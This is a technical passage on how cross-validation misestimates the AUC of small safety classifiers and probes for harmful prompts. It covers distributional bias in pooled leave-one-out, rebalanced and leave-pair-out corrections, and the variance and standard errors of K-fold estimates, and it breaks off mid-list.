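Suppose 20 of 100 labelled prompts are harmful, and a classifier gives every prompt the same score, the share of harmful examples in its training set. Its true AUC is 0.5, since any two new prompts tie. In leave-one-out, holding out a harmful prompt leaves 19 harmful examples among 99, so that prompt scores 0.192. Holding out a benign prompt leaves 20 among 99, so that prompt scores 0.202. All 1,600 pairs of a harmful and a benign prompt are therefore in the wrong order, so the pooled AUC is 0.

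Leave-pair-out holds out one prompt from each class and scores both with the same classifier. Both prompts score 19/98, so every pair ties and the AUC is 0.5. Five-fold cross-validation also gives the correct AUC if each fold contains 4 harmful and 16 benign prompts. Every training set then has 16 harmful examples among 80, so every prompt scores 0.2 and the AUC is 0.5 whether the developer pools the scores or averages over folds.

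Austin, Pe’er and Korem (2025), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, prove that the shift occurs in every dataset. Let $y_j$ be 1 for a harmful example and 0 for a benign one, and let $\mu$ be the mean of all $N$ labels. Without example $j$, the mean label of the training set is

$$\mu_{-j}=\frac{N\mu-y_j}{N-1}.$$

The mean of the training labels falls linearly as the held-out label $y_j$ rises, so their correlation is exactly −1, whatever the data or the classifier. This effect is called distributional bias. It leaks the held-out label into the training set, and a dummy classifier that outputs the negative of the training mean gets a pooled AUC of 1 even on random labels. Ordinary classifiers lean towards the training mean, so in practice the bias nearly always lowers the pooled AUC.

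Holding out more examples at a time weakens the effect. On random datasets of 250 to 300 examples, the dummy's average AUC fell from 1.00 with one example held out to 0.55 with 100 held out. The effect is stronger when the classes are unequal. With four examples held out, the dummy averaged 0.88 when a tenth of the examples were positive and 0.76 when half were.

### Stratified folds that do not divide evenly

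Stratification removes the bias from pooled K-fold only if every training set has the same class balance. With 7 harmful and 100 benign prompts in five folds, stratification puts two harmful prompts in each of two folds and one in each of the other three. The share-only classifier trains on 5 harmful and 80 benign prompts when it scores a fold with two harmful prompts, and on 6 and 80 when it scores a fold with one. Four harmful and 40 benign prompts therefore get the lower score, and three harmful and 60 benign prompts get the higher one. Of the 700 pairs, 120 are in the right order and 340 tie. Counting each tie as half, the pooled AUC is 290/700, or 0.41. Within each fold all pairs tie, so the within-fold AUC is 0.5.

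Austin and colleagues found the same pattern with logistic regression on random data. They held out five examples at a time, stratified as closely as possible. The AUC averaged 0.50 when the dataset had 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% positives, proportions that five examples can match exactly. At 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, which five examples can't match, the AUCs were all below 0.45.

A developer can check for this bias by shuffling the labels and repeating the whole procedure many times. The average AUC should be 0.5. *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies* (Parker, Günter and Bedo, 2007) recommends this test because it also exposes other leaks. *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles* (2026), which classifies readers by their eye movements, applied the test to both versions of K-fold. With class-balanced folds, the within-fold AUC averaged 0.49 to 0.51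 on the tasks where the shuffle left no real signal, and the pooled AUC averaged 0.47 to 0.49 on tasks where each participant had a single label. With unbalanced folds, the pooled average fell to 0.41 on one of those single-label tasks.

The within-fold AUC avoids the problem because both scores in a pair come from the same classifier, so a shift in all of that classifier's scores cannot change their order. O'Connell and Speiser prove that, in stratified designs where every training set has the same number of examples from each class, the expected within-fold AUC equals the expected AUC of a classifier trained on that many examples of each class, regardless of the shuffle. The estimate can still be low because each training set is smaller than the full dataset.

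### Why regularisation enlarges the bias

Real classifiers use the content of the prompt, and the size of the bias depends on how much the content moves their scores. Logistic regression, a common choice for linear probes, gives a prompt with inputs $x$ the score $b+w\cdot x$ on the log-odds scale. Regularisation pulls the weights $w$ towards zero, but software usually leaves the intercept $b$ alone. If the weights reach zero, $b$ equals the log-odds of the training share, which is ln(19/80) = −1.44 when the held-out prompt is harmful and ln(20/79) = −1.37 when it is benign. In general, harmful prompts are at a disadvantage of

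$$\delta=\ln\frac{n_1}{n_1-1}+\ln\frac{n_0}{n_0-1}\approx\frac1{n_1}+\frac1{n_0},$$

or 0.064 here. The size of the smaller class largely determines this number.

A penalty that halves every weight also halves the gap between harmful and benign scores and the spread within each class. The true AUC stays the same, but so does $\delta$, which is now twice as large relative to the scores. As a rough model, suppose the scores in each class are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$ and leaving out an example changes only the intercept. If the true AUC is $A$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, the pooled leave-one-out AUC is about

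$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(A)-\frac{\delta}{\sigma\sqrt2}\right).$$

The table gives its value for a weak and a strong classifier. A smaller $\sigma$ corresponds to a heavier penalty.

| Harmful, benign | True AUC | Pooled, σ = 1 | Pooled, σ = 0.1 | Pooled, σ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 80 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| 20, 80 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| 100, 400 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
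| 100, 400 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The bias is at most about 0.01 in every row with light regularisation, but very heavy regularisation can make a classifier that ranks 95% of pairs correctly look much worse than random.

### Simulations with a known answer

On random data, where the true AUC is 0.5, Austin and colleagues got an average pooled leave-one-out AUC of 0.23 from regularised logistic regression. A random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier, whose scores depended less on the class balance, averaged 0.48.

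Parker and colleagues reported the problem 18 years earlier, in work on classifying tissue samples by gene activity. They found that ten-fold cross-validation with pooled scores could give AUCs below 0.3 on random data. In one simulation with 30 examples, stratifying the folds removed much but not all of the bias, while the within-fold AUC stayed at 0.5. They found no significant bias with a classifier that assigns each example to the nearer class average and ignores how common each class is.

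Neither of these results gives the error for penalised classifiers that perform better than chance. In *Leave-one-out cross-validation, penalization, and differential bias*, Geroldinger, Lusa and colleagues (2023) simulated 12 scenarios with 1,000 datasets each. The datasets had 50 or 100 examples, a quarter or half of them positive, and five input variables with strong, weak or no effects. On each dataset they fitted ordinary logistic regression, a lightly penalised version (Firth's method) and ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the weights. They compared each cross-validated AUC with the fitted model's AUC on 100,000 new examples.

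Geroldinger and colleagues compared five resampling methods, and pooled leave-one-out had the largest bias and the largest typical error. In the worst scenario, its average estimate was 0.274 too low for ridge regression and about a quarter as far off for the other two models. The other four methods did better. These were leave-pair-out, five-fold cross-validation repeated 40 times (averaging the AUC within folds), and two bootstrap methods that correct the AUC on the training data for overfitting. The bootstraps had the smallest typical error in nearly all scenarios. Part of the advantage of one bootstrap comes from a rule that practically stops its estimate from falling below 0.5, which helps when the true AUC is 0.5 or a little above. Geroldinger and colleagues judged the four alternatives too similar to recommend one. The differences between all five methods shrank with stronger effects,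 more data and classes of equal size.

The mean true AUC in this study ranged from 0.5 to 0.684 across scenarios, lower than for most safety filters worth deploying, so the worst case applies more to weak early probes than to finished ones. Leave-one-out had little bias for the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the label. That measure is calculated one example at a time, without comparing scores across classifiers.

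The number of inputs may matter too. Montoya Perez and colleagues tested ridge regression on random datasets of 30 examples. Pooled leave-one-out had a clear negative bias with 10 inputs and none with 1,000. Probes have thousands of inputs, so they may avoid this bias. But every run used the same penalty, and a developer who fits 4,096 weights to 100 prompts may well choose a penalty heavy enough to make the scores nearly constant.

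### Real datasets and the choice of penalty

Austin and colleagues drew 50 examples from each of 49 public datasets and evaluated regularised logistic regression by leave-one-out, with and without the class-balance correction described below. The median AUC was 0.74 with ordinary leave-one-out and 0.81 with the correction. On several datasets ordinary leave-one-out gave an AUC of 0, whereas the corrected AUC was never below 0.4. The two estimates agreed where the classifier was nearly perfect. The true AUCs are unknown, so the higher estimates are not necessarily more accurate, but an AUC of 0 on real data is hard to explain except by a bias in ordinary leave-one-out.

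The change was much smaller when they reanalysed four published medical classifiers. The AUCs rose from 0.692 to 0.697, from 0.817 to 0.833, from 0.818 to 0.824 and from 0.796 to 0.817. Parker and colleagues likewise found that on a breast cancer dataset, with 50 samples and a linear classifier, the bias was well below the standard error of about 0.07.

Even a small bias can mislead a developer who uses the AUC to choose between classifiers, because it doesn't affect them all equally. A preprint of the same work, Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), gives the AUC for 13 strengths of regularisation on the second of the four medical problems, predicting side effects of cancer immunotherapy. At the four heaviest penalties, ordinary leave-one-out gave an AUC of 0.00 and the corrected version about 0.84. Ordinary leave-one-out gave its highest AUC, 0.817, at the five lightest penalties. The corrected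 AUC of those classifiers was 0.832, against 0.845 for the best penalty, so choosing one of them would lower the AUC by about 0.013, a modest loss and far smaller than the error in the estimates that led to the choice.

Nested cross-validation uses an inner round to choose the penalty and an outer round to estimate the AUC. It does not help if the outer round is ordinary leave-one-out. On random data, this version still gave AUCs below 0.5.

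### Rebalanced leave-one-out

Austin and colleagues propose a correction, rebalanced leave-one-out, that removes one more example from each training set. When the held-out prompt is harmful, the developer also drops a random benign example, and when it is benign, a random harmful one. In the dataset with 20 harmful and 80 benign prompts, every classifier then trains on 19 harmful and 79 benign examples. The share-only classifier therefore gives every prompt a score of 19/98, so its AUC is 0.5. Parker and colleagues had already described this procedure as balanced leave-one-out, along with a K-fold version that removes at most one example of each class from a training set.

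The procedure takes 100 fits, the same number as ordinary leave-one-out, but uses one fewer training example in each. The result also depends slightly on which examples the developer drops. To remove this dependence, Austin and colleagues suggest training a classifier for every example that could be dropped. For the dataset above, this means fitting the same 1,600 classifiers as leave-pair-out. An advantage of rebalancing over leave-pair-out is that each prompt ends up with a single score, so the developer can draw an ordinary ROC curve.

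Korem Lab's *RebalancedCV*, a Python package that works with scikit-learn, implements the method for leave-one-out, stratified K-fold and leave-P-out. Its documentation tests logistic regression with an automatically chosen penalty on 100 random examples with 10 inputs. The AUC is 0.00 with ordinary leave-one-out and 0.48 with the rebalanced version.

Austin and colleagues advise against the simpler approach of keeping the training sets as they are and adjusting the scores afterwards, for instance by subtracting each classifier's average score on its own training data. They found cases where this made the estimated AUC too high, including nearest-neighbour classifiers that use only a few neighbours.

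### Scores on different scales

Two classifiers' scores may not be comparable even when class balance is equal. The classifiers have trained on different examples, and if the developer tunes the penalty separately for each fold or fine-tunes a language model from a different random start, their scores can differ in level and spread. For example, one classifier might give a harmful prompt 0.9 and a benign prompt 0.6, while another gives a different harmful prompt 0.5 and a different benign prompt 0.2. Each classifier ranks its own pair correctly, so the within-fold AUC is 1. Pooling the four scores adds two comparisons, and in one of them the harmful prompt, at 0.5, scores below the benign prompt, at 0.6. Only three of the four comparisons are then correct, so the pooled AUC is 0.75.

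Parker and colleagues distinguish this effect from distributional bias by its direction. Random differences between classifiers add noise to the ranking and pull the pooled AUC towards 0.5, whereas distributional bias pulls it towards 0. On the breast cancer data, the pooled AUCs remained slightly below the within-fold ones even after balancing, and they attribute this remaining gap to the random differences. In the eye-movement study, the effect was typically small, with pooled and within-fold AUCs differing by a median of 0.002 and at most 0.051 across 565 results. The gap could well be larger for a filter fine-tuned separately for each fold, because language models trained on small samples often differ from run to run.

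Some publications still favour pooling. *Model validation in machine learning* recommends it for measures such as accuracy because readers can recompute the result from a single table of correct and incorrect predictions. The *Reference Manual of MEDiml* (2026), which documents software for analysing medical images, combines ten test folds into one ROC curve to imitate leave-one-out, and describes the approach as known for minimising bias. That reputation comes from using leave-one-out with measures that score each example separately, and it does not carry over to the AUC.

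Parker and colleagues recommend averaging the within-fold AUCs. According to Montoya Perez and colleagues, *An experimental comparison of cross-validation techniques*, a 2011 simulation study by Airola and colleagues, found that averaging removes the negative bias but gives highly variable estimates on small datasets. Airola and colleagues prefer leave-pair-out, whose variance in their simulations was as low as that of the best alternatives. They also point to fast algorithms that compute it for regularised least squares, a close relative of logistic regression, so the large number of fits is less of an obstacle there. The medical study *Correcting for Optimistic Prediction in Small Data Sets* arrived at leave-pair-out independently, and its authors learned only afterwards that it already existed in machine learning.

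### When the bias matters for a safety filter

The size of the bias depends mostly on the number of harmful examples. With 10 harmful and 1,000 benign prompts, $\delta$ is about 0.11. With only three harmful prompts it is about 0.41, because holding one out removes a third of the class. Collecting more benign prompts barely changes either number. Tyagi and Heimersheim's setting, with one to ten positive examples, is therefore about the worst one for pooled leave-one-out. With several hundred examples in each class and a probe that separates the classes well, the bias is usually too small to notice.

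The understatement is worse when the signal is weak, for instance when the classifier uses an early layer of a language model that contains little information about harm. The classifier's scores then depend mainly on the class balance, and an AUC of 0.35 may mean only that the layer is uninformative. In a similar situation, *Cohort Effects, Not Treatment Response, Dominate Public Immunotherapy Cohorts* (2026) sensibly bases its main results on within-fold AUCs from repeated stratified five-fold cross-validation. It uses leave-one-out only as a secondary check and warns that leave-one-out tends to give AUCs below 0.5 when there is no signal.

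*Recent paper*, a thread on the forum for the statistical software Stan, discusses what the findings of Austin and colleagues mean for leave-one-out in Bayesian modelling. One commenter says the bias has long been known and expects it to be small for the log score, which rewards a model for giving high probability to what happened. The commenter argues that two models compared on the same data have similar biases, and that any remaining bias is much smaller than the uncertainty in the comparison. But the commenter accepts that the bias can be larger for accuracy and the AUC, and that balancing may then help.

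Austin and colleagues also say that the effect was fairly small in some of their cases, but argue that the correction is worth making anyway because it takes so little effort. That argument is convincing for the AUC of a small probe. The reassurance about comparisons does not apply to two probes with different penalties, since the more heavily penalised one can lose far more of its measured AUC.

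## How much the estimates vary

Distributional bias affects only pooled scores, but every cross-validated AUC has two other sources of error. First, it is usually biased downward because it measures classifiers trained on fewer examples than the deployed one. Second, it varies by chance with the sample of prompts and how they are shuffled into folds. According to an old rule of thumb, using more folds reduces the downward bias but increases the variance, so leave-one-out is the least biased and most variable method.

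Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2025), in *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error*, describe the usual argument about variance. With more folds, the training sets share more examples, so the classifiers are more alike and their errors tend to be more correlated. Averaging correlated errors removes less noise than averaging independent ones. With 100 prompts, two five-fold training sets share 60 of their 80 prompts, while two leave-one-out training sets share 98 of their 99. *Model validation in machine learning* is more cautious, saying that leave-one-out trains on almost all the data, but its held-out losses can be unstable and its heavy computation does not guarantee low variance.

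The rule is right about bias. O'Connell and Speiser prove that its claim about variance is wrong under fairly ordinary conditions, but Nachum and colleagues describe classifiers for which that claim is right.

### Bias from smaller training sets

If a classifier improves with more data, cross-validation underestimates the AUC the developer will get by training on every example. Repeating the cross-validation does not help, because the training sets stay the same size.

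O'Connell and Speiser calculate how the AUC depends on training size in a simulated problem with two inputs and about 42% positive examples. The classifier is a kernel smoother, which predicts a weighted average of the outcomes of nearby training examples. After training on $m$ examples, its expected AUC is about $0.816-c/m$, with $c=0.817$. K-fold trains on $m=n(K-1)/K$ of the $n$ examples, so it understates the AUC of the classifier trained on all $n$ by about

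$$\frac{c}{m}-\frac{c}{n}=\frac{c}{n(K-1)}.$$

With 250 examples, this is 0.0033 for two folds, 0.0008 for five and 0.0004 for ten. All three are much smaller than the standard deviation of the estimate, about 0.028.

However, a classifier with two inputs learns quickly, while a probe with thousands of inputs and few harmful examples may still be improving steeply when it has used all the data. Suppose the probe's expected AUC is $0.95-8/m$, where $m$ is the number of training prompts (the figures are invented). Trained on all 100 prompts, it has an AUC of 0.87. Five-fold cross-validation trains on 80 prompts and estimates 0.85 on average, a bias large enough to matter. Ten-fold, with 90 training prompts, estimates 0.861, and leave-pair-out, with 98, estimates 0.868.

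### The two roles of an example

Each example affects a cross-validated estimate in two ways. Its own result counts towards the estimate when it is in a test fold, and it changes the classifier that scores other examples when it is in a training set. A mislabelled prompt, for instance, is likely to count as an error in testing, and training on it makes the classifier slightly worse at scoring other prompts.

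O'Connell and Speiser build their theory on these two roles. For a measure that scores one example at a time, such as the error rate, they write the estimate $\widehat R$ in essentially this form:

$$\widehat R-R_m=\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i\,a_i+\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,b_i+\text{joint effects}.$$

$R_m$ is the expected result for a classifier trained on $m$ examples. The testing effect $a_i$ is the difference between the expected loss on example $i$ and the average loss. The training effect $b_i$ is $m$ times the change in the classifier's expected performance from training on example $i$. The weight $v_i$ is example $i$'s share of all the testing, and $w_i$ is its share of all the training. Joint effects depend on two or more examples together.

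In K-fold, both weights are $1/n$ whatever the number of folds. This is obvious for testing, because every example has one turn in a test fold. For training, take 100 prompts. With five folds, a prompt is in four training sets, each of which produces a fifth of the estimate, and it makes up 1/80 of each. Its weight is 4 × 1/5 × 1/80 = 0.01. With leave-one-out, the weight is 99 × 1/100 × 1/99, which is again 0.01. The variance, leaving aside joint effects, is therefore

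$$\frac{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_T^2+2\gamma}{n},$$

where $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_T^2$ are the variances of the testing and training effects and $\gamma$ is their covariance. This is the first-order variance, and the number of folds does not appear in it.

Shared training data has the same average effect in two-fold and leave-one-out cross-validation. With two folds, about half of all pairs of prompts are in the same test fold and so are scored by the same classifier, while the other half are scored by classifiers whose training sets have nothing in common. With leave-one-out, every pair is scored by classifiers with nearly the same training set. The overlap argument is wrong because it is based only on training sets from different folds, which leaves out the pairs in the same test fold.

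The training role can be important. In the simulated problem, the terms $\sigma_T^2+2\gamma$ account for 45% of the first-order variance of the Brier score. For the AUC, their sum is negative, so the variance is about 5% smaller than it would be with testing effects alone.

The result that K does not matter at first order assumes that joint effects are small, that the testing and training effects stabilize as the training set grows, and that each fit depends only on its own training set. A developer breaks the last condition by choosing a total ridge penalty for 100 prompts and keeping it when training on 50. The penalty per training example then doubles, so two-fold cross-validation evaluates a more heavily regularized probe than leave-one-out does.

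### Sampling variance and split noise

The total variance has two parts. Sampling variance comes from which examples the developer happened to collect. Split noise comes from how the shuffle happened to assign those examples to folds. O'Connell and Speiser prove that for $R$ independent repetitions of K-fold,

$$\text{total variance}=\text{sampling variance}+\frac{\text{split noise of one run}}{R}.$$

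This is exact at every sample size. Repeated K-fold averages over shuffles of the same examples, so it leaves the sampling variance unchanged.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the sampling standard deviation is 0.030 and the split-noise standard deviation is 0.012. Variances add, so the total standard deviation of one run is

$$\sqrt{0.030^2+0.012^2}=0.0323.$$

Five repetitions reduce it to 0.0305 and ten to 0.0302, but no number of repetitions brings it below 0.030. The possible gain is small, and most of it comes from the first few repetitions. The spread of the ten AUCs reflects only the noise from how the data are split, so it cannot serve as a standard error for the estimate.

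Repetition makes the result easier to reproduce. If two developers each run five-fold cross-validation once on the same data with different shuffles, the difference between their AUCs has a standard deviation of about 0.017. With ten repetitions each, the standard deviation falls to about 0.005.

Split noise is larger for classifiers that depend heavily on a few training examples. O'Connell and Speiser repeated five-fold cross-validation six times on datasets of 25 examples. After averaging the six runs, the remaining split noise was 0.6% of the sampling variance for a rule that predicts the training average and 2.8% for one that copies the nearest training example. Multiplying by six gives about 4% and 17% for a single run. Their variance excludes randomness in training, such as the random initialization of a fine-tuned language model. Each repetition fits new models, so repeating also averages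 over some of that randomness and is probably more useful for fine-tuned filters than the formula implies.

For the AUC, methods that train on the same numbers of harmful and benign examples have the same sampling variance, so their variances differ only because of split noise. With more repeats, the variance of repeated five-fold approaches the sampling variance for training sets of 80% of the data, which can differ slightly from the variance of leave-one-out.

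### The effect of more folds on ordinary losses

After accounting for the first-order variance, small differences in variance remain between fold counts. For measures that score one example at a time, more folds usually give a lower variance. Leave-one-out has no split noise, because there is only one way to leave out every example in turn, so its variance is just the sampling variance at a training size of $n-1$. If sampling variance does not rise with training size, no K-fold scheme has a lower variance than leave-one-out, apart from differences too small for the theory to resolve.

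The simulation results are consistent with this. With 250 examples, the variance of the estimated Brier score was 19% higher for two-fold cross-validation than for leave-one-out, 3% higher for five-fold and 1% higher for ten-fold. With 1,000 examples, it was 4% higher for two-fold and less than 1% higher for five-fold.

If one more condition holds, a developer with a fixed number of fits should also use them for more folds rather than for repetitions, for instance one run of 50 folds instead of ten runs of five. Training on one unusual example typically lowers the loss on a similar one, while training on both distorts the classifier more than training on one. The theorem requires that the covariance between these two joint effects, taken over pairs of examples, is not positive.

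O'Connell and Speiser expect both conditions to hold for ordinary classifiers but give exceptions. One is a rule that predicts a risk halfway between the share of positives in the training data and 0.75. When the true share is between 5/12 and 1/2, the rule's sampling variance rises with training size, and leave-one-out loses its advantage. The condition on pairs can fail for an overconfident classifier. For example, when a tenth of examples are positive, it fails for a rule that multiplies the log-odds of the training share by more than about 1.57.

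### Why the AUC is different

Using more folds can increase the variance of the AUC estimate. When K-fold cross-validation computes the AUC within each fold, it compares only 1/K of the harmful-benign pairs, and reshuffling the data changes which pairs it compares. Overlap between the training sets does not cause this increase.

This matters because the result of a comparison depends on the pair as well as on each prompt separately. A harmful prompt written as a short story may score above most benign prompts but below a benign short story. Let $\varsigma^2$ be the variance of this pair-specific effect, after removing each prompt's average effect. Paired K-fold averages the effect over all $n_1n_0$ pairs, while within-fold K-fold averages it over $n_1n_0/K$ of them. The missing pairs add about

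$$\frac{(K-1)\,\varsigma^2}{n_1n_0}$$

to the variance, all of it split noise. In the simulated problem $\varsigma^2$ is about 0.06. If it were the same for a filter with 40 harmful and 60 benign prompts, the added noise would have a standard deviation of 0.010 with five folds, 0.015 with ten and 0.022 with twenty. With 10 harmful and 90 benign prompts there are fewer pairs, and the figures for five and ten folds rise to 0.016 and 0.024.

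Another part of the split noise comes from which prompts are used together for training, and it shrinks as K grows. The total can therefore be lowest at an intermediate number of folds. O'Connell and Speiser measured the total variance on 100,000 simulated datasets at each sample size, and the split noise on 6,000 datasets with 30 shuffles each. The table gives their results for a single run of within-fold K-fold, converted to standard deviations (SD).

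| Examples | Folds | Total SD of the AUC | Split-noise SD | Split noise as share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2 | 0.0293 | 0.0095 | 10.5% |
| 250 | 5 | 0.0278 | 0.0053 | 3.6% |
| 250 | 10 | 0.0279 | 0.0064 | 5.2% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.0136 | 0.0025 | 3.3% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.0134 | 0.0013 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.0134 | 0.0016 | 1.4% |

Five folds had a slightly lower variance than ten at every sample size, and two folds had the highest. With the constants from the simulation, the theoretical formula gives the lowest variance at six folds for a single run. With ten repetitions, the lowest variance is at ten folds, because repetition removes most of the noise from missing pairs. In both cases, the variance is almost as low at the neighbouring fold counts.

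The choice between K-fold and Monte Carlo made a much larger difference. Ten Monte Carlo runs that each tested on a random tenth of 250 examples took as many fits as one ten-fold run, but their average had a standard deviation of 0.0387, compared with 0.0279 for ten-fold. The Monte Carlo runs never tested about a third of the examples.

Paired K-fold has the same sampling variance as within-fold K-fold but none of the noise from missing pairs. Its remaining noise comes only from which prompts of the same class share a fold. With the same number of repetitions, paired K-fold's variance is never higher than within-fold K-fold's, up to terms that vanish faster than $1/n^2$. But paired K-fold needs K times as many fits, and for a fixed number of fits the theorem guarantees an advantage only when K is large enough.

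Leave-pair-out, the limiting case of paired K-fold, has no split noise. It has the lowest variance of these methods if its sampling variance is no higher than theirs. These claims come from the proofs, because the simulation did not include paired K-fold or leave-pair-out, but they are consistent with the simulations by Airola and colleagues.

Leave-pair-out estimates may vary only slightly less than those from a single five-fold run. With the simulation's constants and 250 examples, the formula gives leave-pair-out a standard deviation of about 0.0272, while a single five-fold run had 0.0278. Leave-pair-out would need about 15,000 fits to achieve this reduction. Split noise may be a larger share of the variance for a probe with thousands of inputs or a fine-tuned filter, because these models can change more when a few training examples change.

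These K-fold results all assume stratified folds. Without stratification, the training sets' class balance also changes from shuffle to shuffle, which adds split noise.

### When the number of folds matters more

*Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority* (Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger, 2026) studies classification error instead of the AUC. It analyzes the mean squared difference between the cross-validated error and the true error of the classifier trained on all $n$ examples. Its main example is the majority rule, which gives every prompt the label that is more common in the training set. The labels are fair coin tosses, so the rule's true error is always 50%.

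Suppose 50 of 100 prompts have the label "harmful". Leaving out a harmful prompt leaves 49 harmful and 50 benign, so the majority-label rule predicts "benign" and is wrong. Leaving out a benign prompt makes it predict "harmful", which is also wrong. Leave-one-out therefore gives an error of 100%. Such a tie occurs in about 8% of datasets of this size. With larger folds, when the labels are almost evenly split, removing a fold still tends to make the rule predict the wrong label for most prompts in that fold, but the errors are far less extreme.

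Nachum and colleagues derive an exact formula for the mean squared error of the estimate. With 100 examples, its square root has these values.

| Method | Typical error of the estimate |
|---|---|
| Separate test set of 100 examples | 0.050 |
| Two-fold | 0.064 |
| Five-fold | 0.070 |
| Ten-fold | 0.078 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.150 |

For this rule, the old advice about variance is correct. As long as each fold contains many examples, the mean squared error is proportional to $\sqrt{K}/n$, while for leave-one-out it shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$. Two folds are best in large samples. The 2025 paper singles out three folds, which minimise the covariance between folds but not the full error.

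The same example yields a general lower bound for any method that picks the classifier with the fewest training errors from a set of at least two different classifiers. For every number of folds $K$, there is a data distribution for which the mean squared error is at least a constant times $\sqrt{K}/n$. The proof uses copies of a single prompt with coin-toss labels, so any such method has to predict the more common label, as the majority rule does. Even with the best number of folds, the mean squared error is about 1.64 times that of a separate test set of $n$ examples.

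Cross-validation can do even worse. Nachum and colleagues construct a rule whose prediction flips each time the number of positive labels passes another multiple of the square root of the fold size. For this rule, the cross-validation estimate has a mean squared error of order $K/n$, so averaging over all K folds reduces the error by at most a constant factor compared with testing on one fold.

In their other example, many folds work better. Each label is an exact linear function of $d$ inputs, modulo a prime such as 101, and the learner picks at random one of the linear functions that fit its training data. With $d$ = 90, training on 100 examples almost always identifies the correct function, so the deployed classifier makes no errors. Five-fold trains on only 80 examples, which a vast number of functions fit, and almost any wrong function has an error rate of about 99%. The five-fold estimate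 is therefore about 99% when the true error rate is zero. Leave-one-out trains on 99 examples and correctly estimates zero. This advantage disappears with fewer than 90 examples, because the deployed classifier is then probably wrong as well.

Nachum and colleagues attribute the contrast to two main parts of the mean squared error. One is the difference in true error between the fold classifiers and the deployed classifier, which usually shrinks with more folds. The other is the covariance between the results of different folds, which can rise with more folds. The difference in true error dominates for the linear learner and the covariance dominates for the majority rule, so no single K is best for every classifier.

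### Why the two sets of results are compatible

Neither group discusses the other's results, so the comparison here is an inference from their definitions and proofs.

O'Connell and Speiser can ignore K at first order only when joint effects are small. For the majority rule on coin-toss labels, almost all the effects are joint. The rule's true error is 50% whatever the training data, so a single example has no training effect. The expected loss on any tested example is also about 50%, so there is hardly any testing effect. The variance comes from close votes, in which the effect of one example depends on all the others.

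The total variance is still exactly the sum of sampling variance and split noise. Leave-one-out has no split noise, so its large error on coin-toss labels is all sampling variance. Two-fold cross-validation trains on half the data and has a much smaller total variance, so sampling variance must rise with training size for the majority rule. The theorem favouring leave-one-out excludes this case.

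The lower bound is for the worst-case distribution, and typical data can be far from it. With 1,000 labels set by coin toss, the probability of an exact tie is about 2.5%. If 60% of prompts in the population are harmful, it is about three in 100 billion. The majority rule then makes the same prediction in practically every fold, and the number of folds hardly matters.

The linear-learner example reflects a difference in targets. O'Connell and Speiser study the variance of the estimate around the average performance of classifiers trained on $m$ examples, while Nachum and colleagues measure the estimate's distance from the performance of the one classifier trained on all $n$. In the example with 90 inputs, the five-fold estimate is close to 99% for nearly every dataset, so its variance is low, but its bias is very large. The difference in targets does not explain the majority-rule example,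 because that rule's true error is 50% at every training size.

The lower bound is also for classification error and does not carry over directly to the AUC. The majority rule gives every prompt the same score, so within-fold K-fold, paired K-fold and leave-pair-out all give an AUC of exactly 0.5, although pooled leave-one-out can still fail because of distributional bias. A method that chose between a ranking and its reverse, depending on which fitted the training data better, would still have near-ties even with leave-pair-out. A similar bound for the AUC is therefore plausible, but neither group proves one. The closest practical case is probably a probe that has hardly any signal and whose training includes choosing between two almost equally good layers of the language model, because leaving out a few prompts can reverse that choice.

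## Smoothness and standard errors

O'Connell and Speiser measured the variance of a cross-validated AUC by simulating 100,000 datasets, but a developer has to estimate it from one. The square root of that estimate is the standard error, and the usual 95% interval is the AUC plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With 40 harmful and 60 benign prompts and an AUC of 0.87, the interval typically runs from about 0.80 to 0.94. The quick formulas tend to make the interval too narrow, and the more careful ones need many more model fits. All of them assume i.i.d. prompts, and related prompts need wider intervals.

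### The spread between folds

Five-fold cross-validation produces five within-fold AUCs. Dividing their standard deviation by √5 gives a quick standard error for their mean, but this formula assumes that the five AUCs are independent. They are dependent because the classifiers share most of their training data and each fold's prompts help train the classifiers that score the other folds.

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, worked out what this does to an estimated error rate. Let $e_i$ be 1 if the classifier gets held-out example $i$ wrong and 0 if it gets it right. For i.i.d. examples, three numbers describe how these errors vary: the variance $\sigma^2$ of a single error, the covariance $c_{\text{same}}$ of two errors in the same fold, and the covariance $c_{\text{diff}}$ of two errors in different folds. With $q=n/K$ examples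 in each fold, the variance of the cross-validated error rate is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+\frac{q-1}{n}\,c_{\text{same}}+\frac{n-q}{n}\,c_{\text{diff}}.$$

Even tiny covariances between errors matter, because the variance of the estimate includes one for every pair of examples. Suppose 100 examples in five folds have an error rate of 20%, so $\sigma^2$ is 0.16, and both covariances are 0.0008, a correlation of 0.005. The standard deviation of the estimate is then 0.049, compared with 0.040 if the errors were independent.

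The fold-based formula, which divides the sample variance of the K fold results by K, has the expected value

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+\frac{q-1}{n}\,c_{\text{same}}-\frac{c_{\text{diff}}}{K}.$$

As Yousef shows, this differs from the true variance by exactly $-c_{\text{diff}}$. In the example, the formula gives a standard error of about 0.040, which omits nearly all of the effect of the covariances. Shared training data can raise or lower all five results together, which increases the variance of their average but doesn't change the differences between them.

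Yousef expects $c_{\text{diff}}$ to be positive and the bias to vanish as the dataset grows, because simulations suggest that $c_{\text{diff}}$ falls in proportion to $1/n$. But the variance does too, so the standard error can stay too small by the same percentage however large the dataset is.

Bengio and Grandvalet also prove that no formula applied to the errors from one K-fold run gives an unbiased estimate of the variance for every population. The difficulty is easy to see for formulas that combine products of errors. If $\mu$ is the average error rate, then

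- $e_i^2$ has expected value $\sigma^2+\mu^2$,
- $e_ie_j$ has expected value $c_{\text{same}}+\mu^2$ for two examples in the same fold, and
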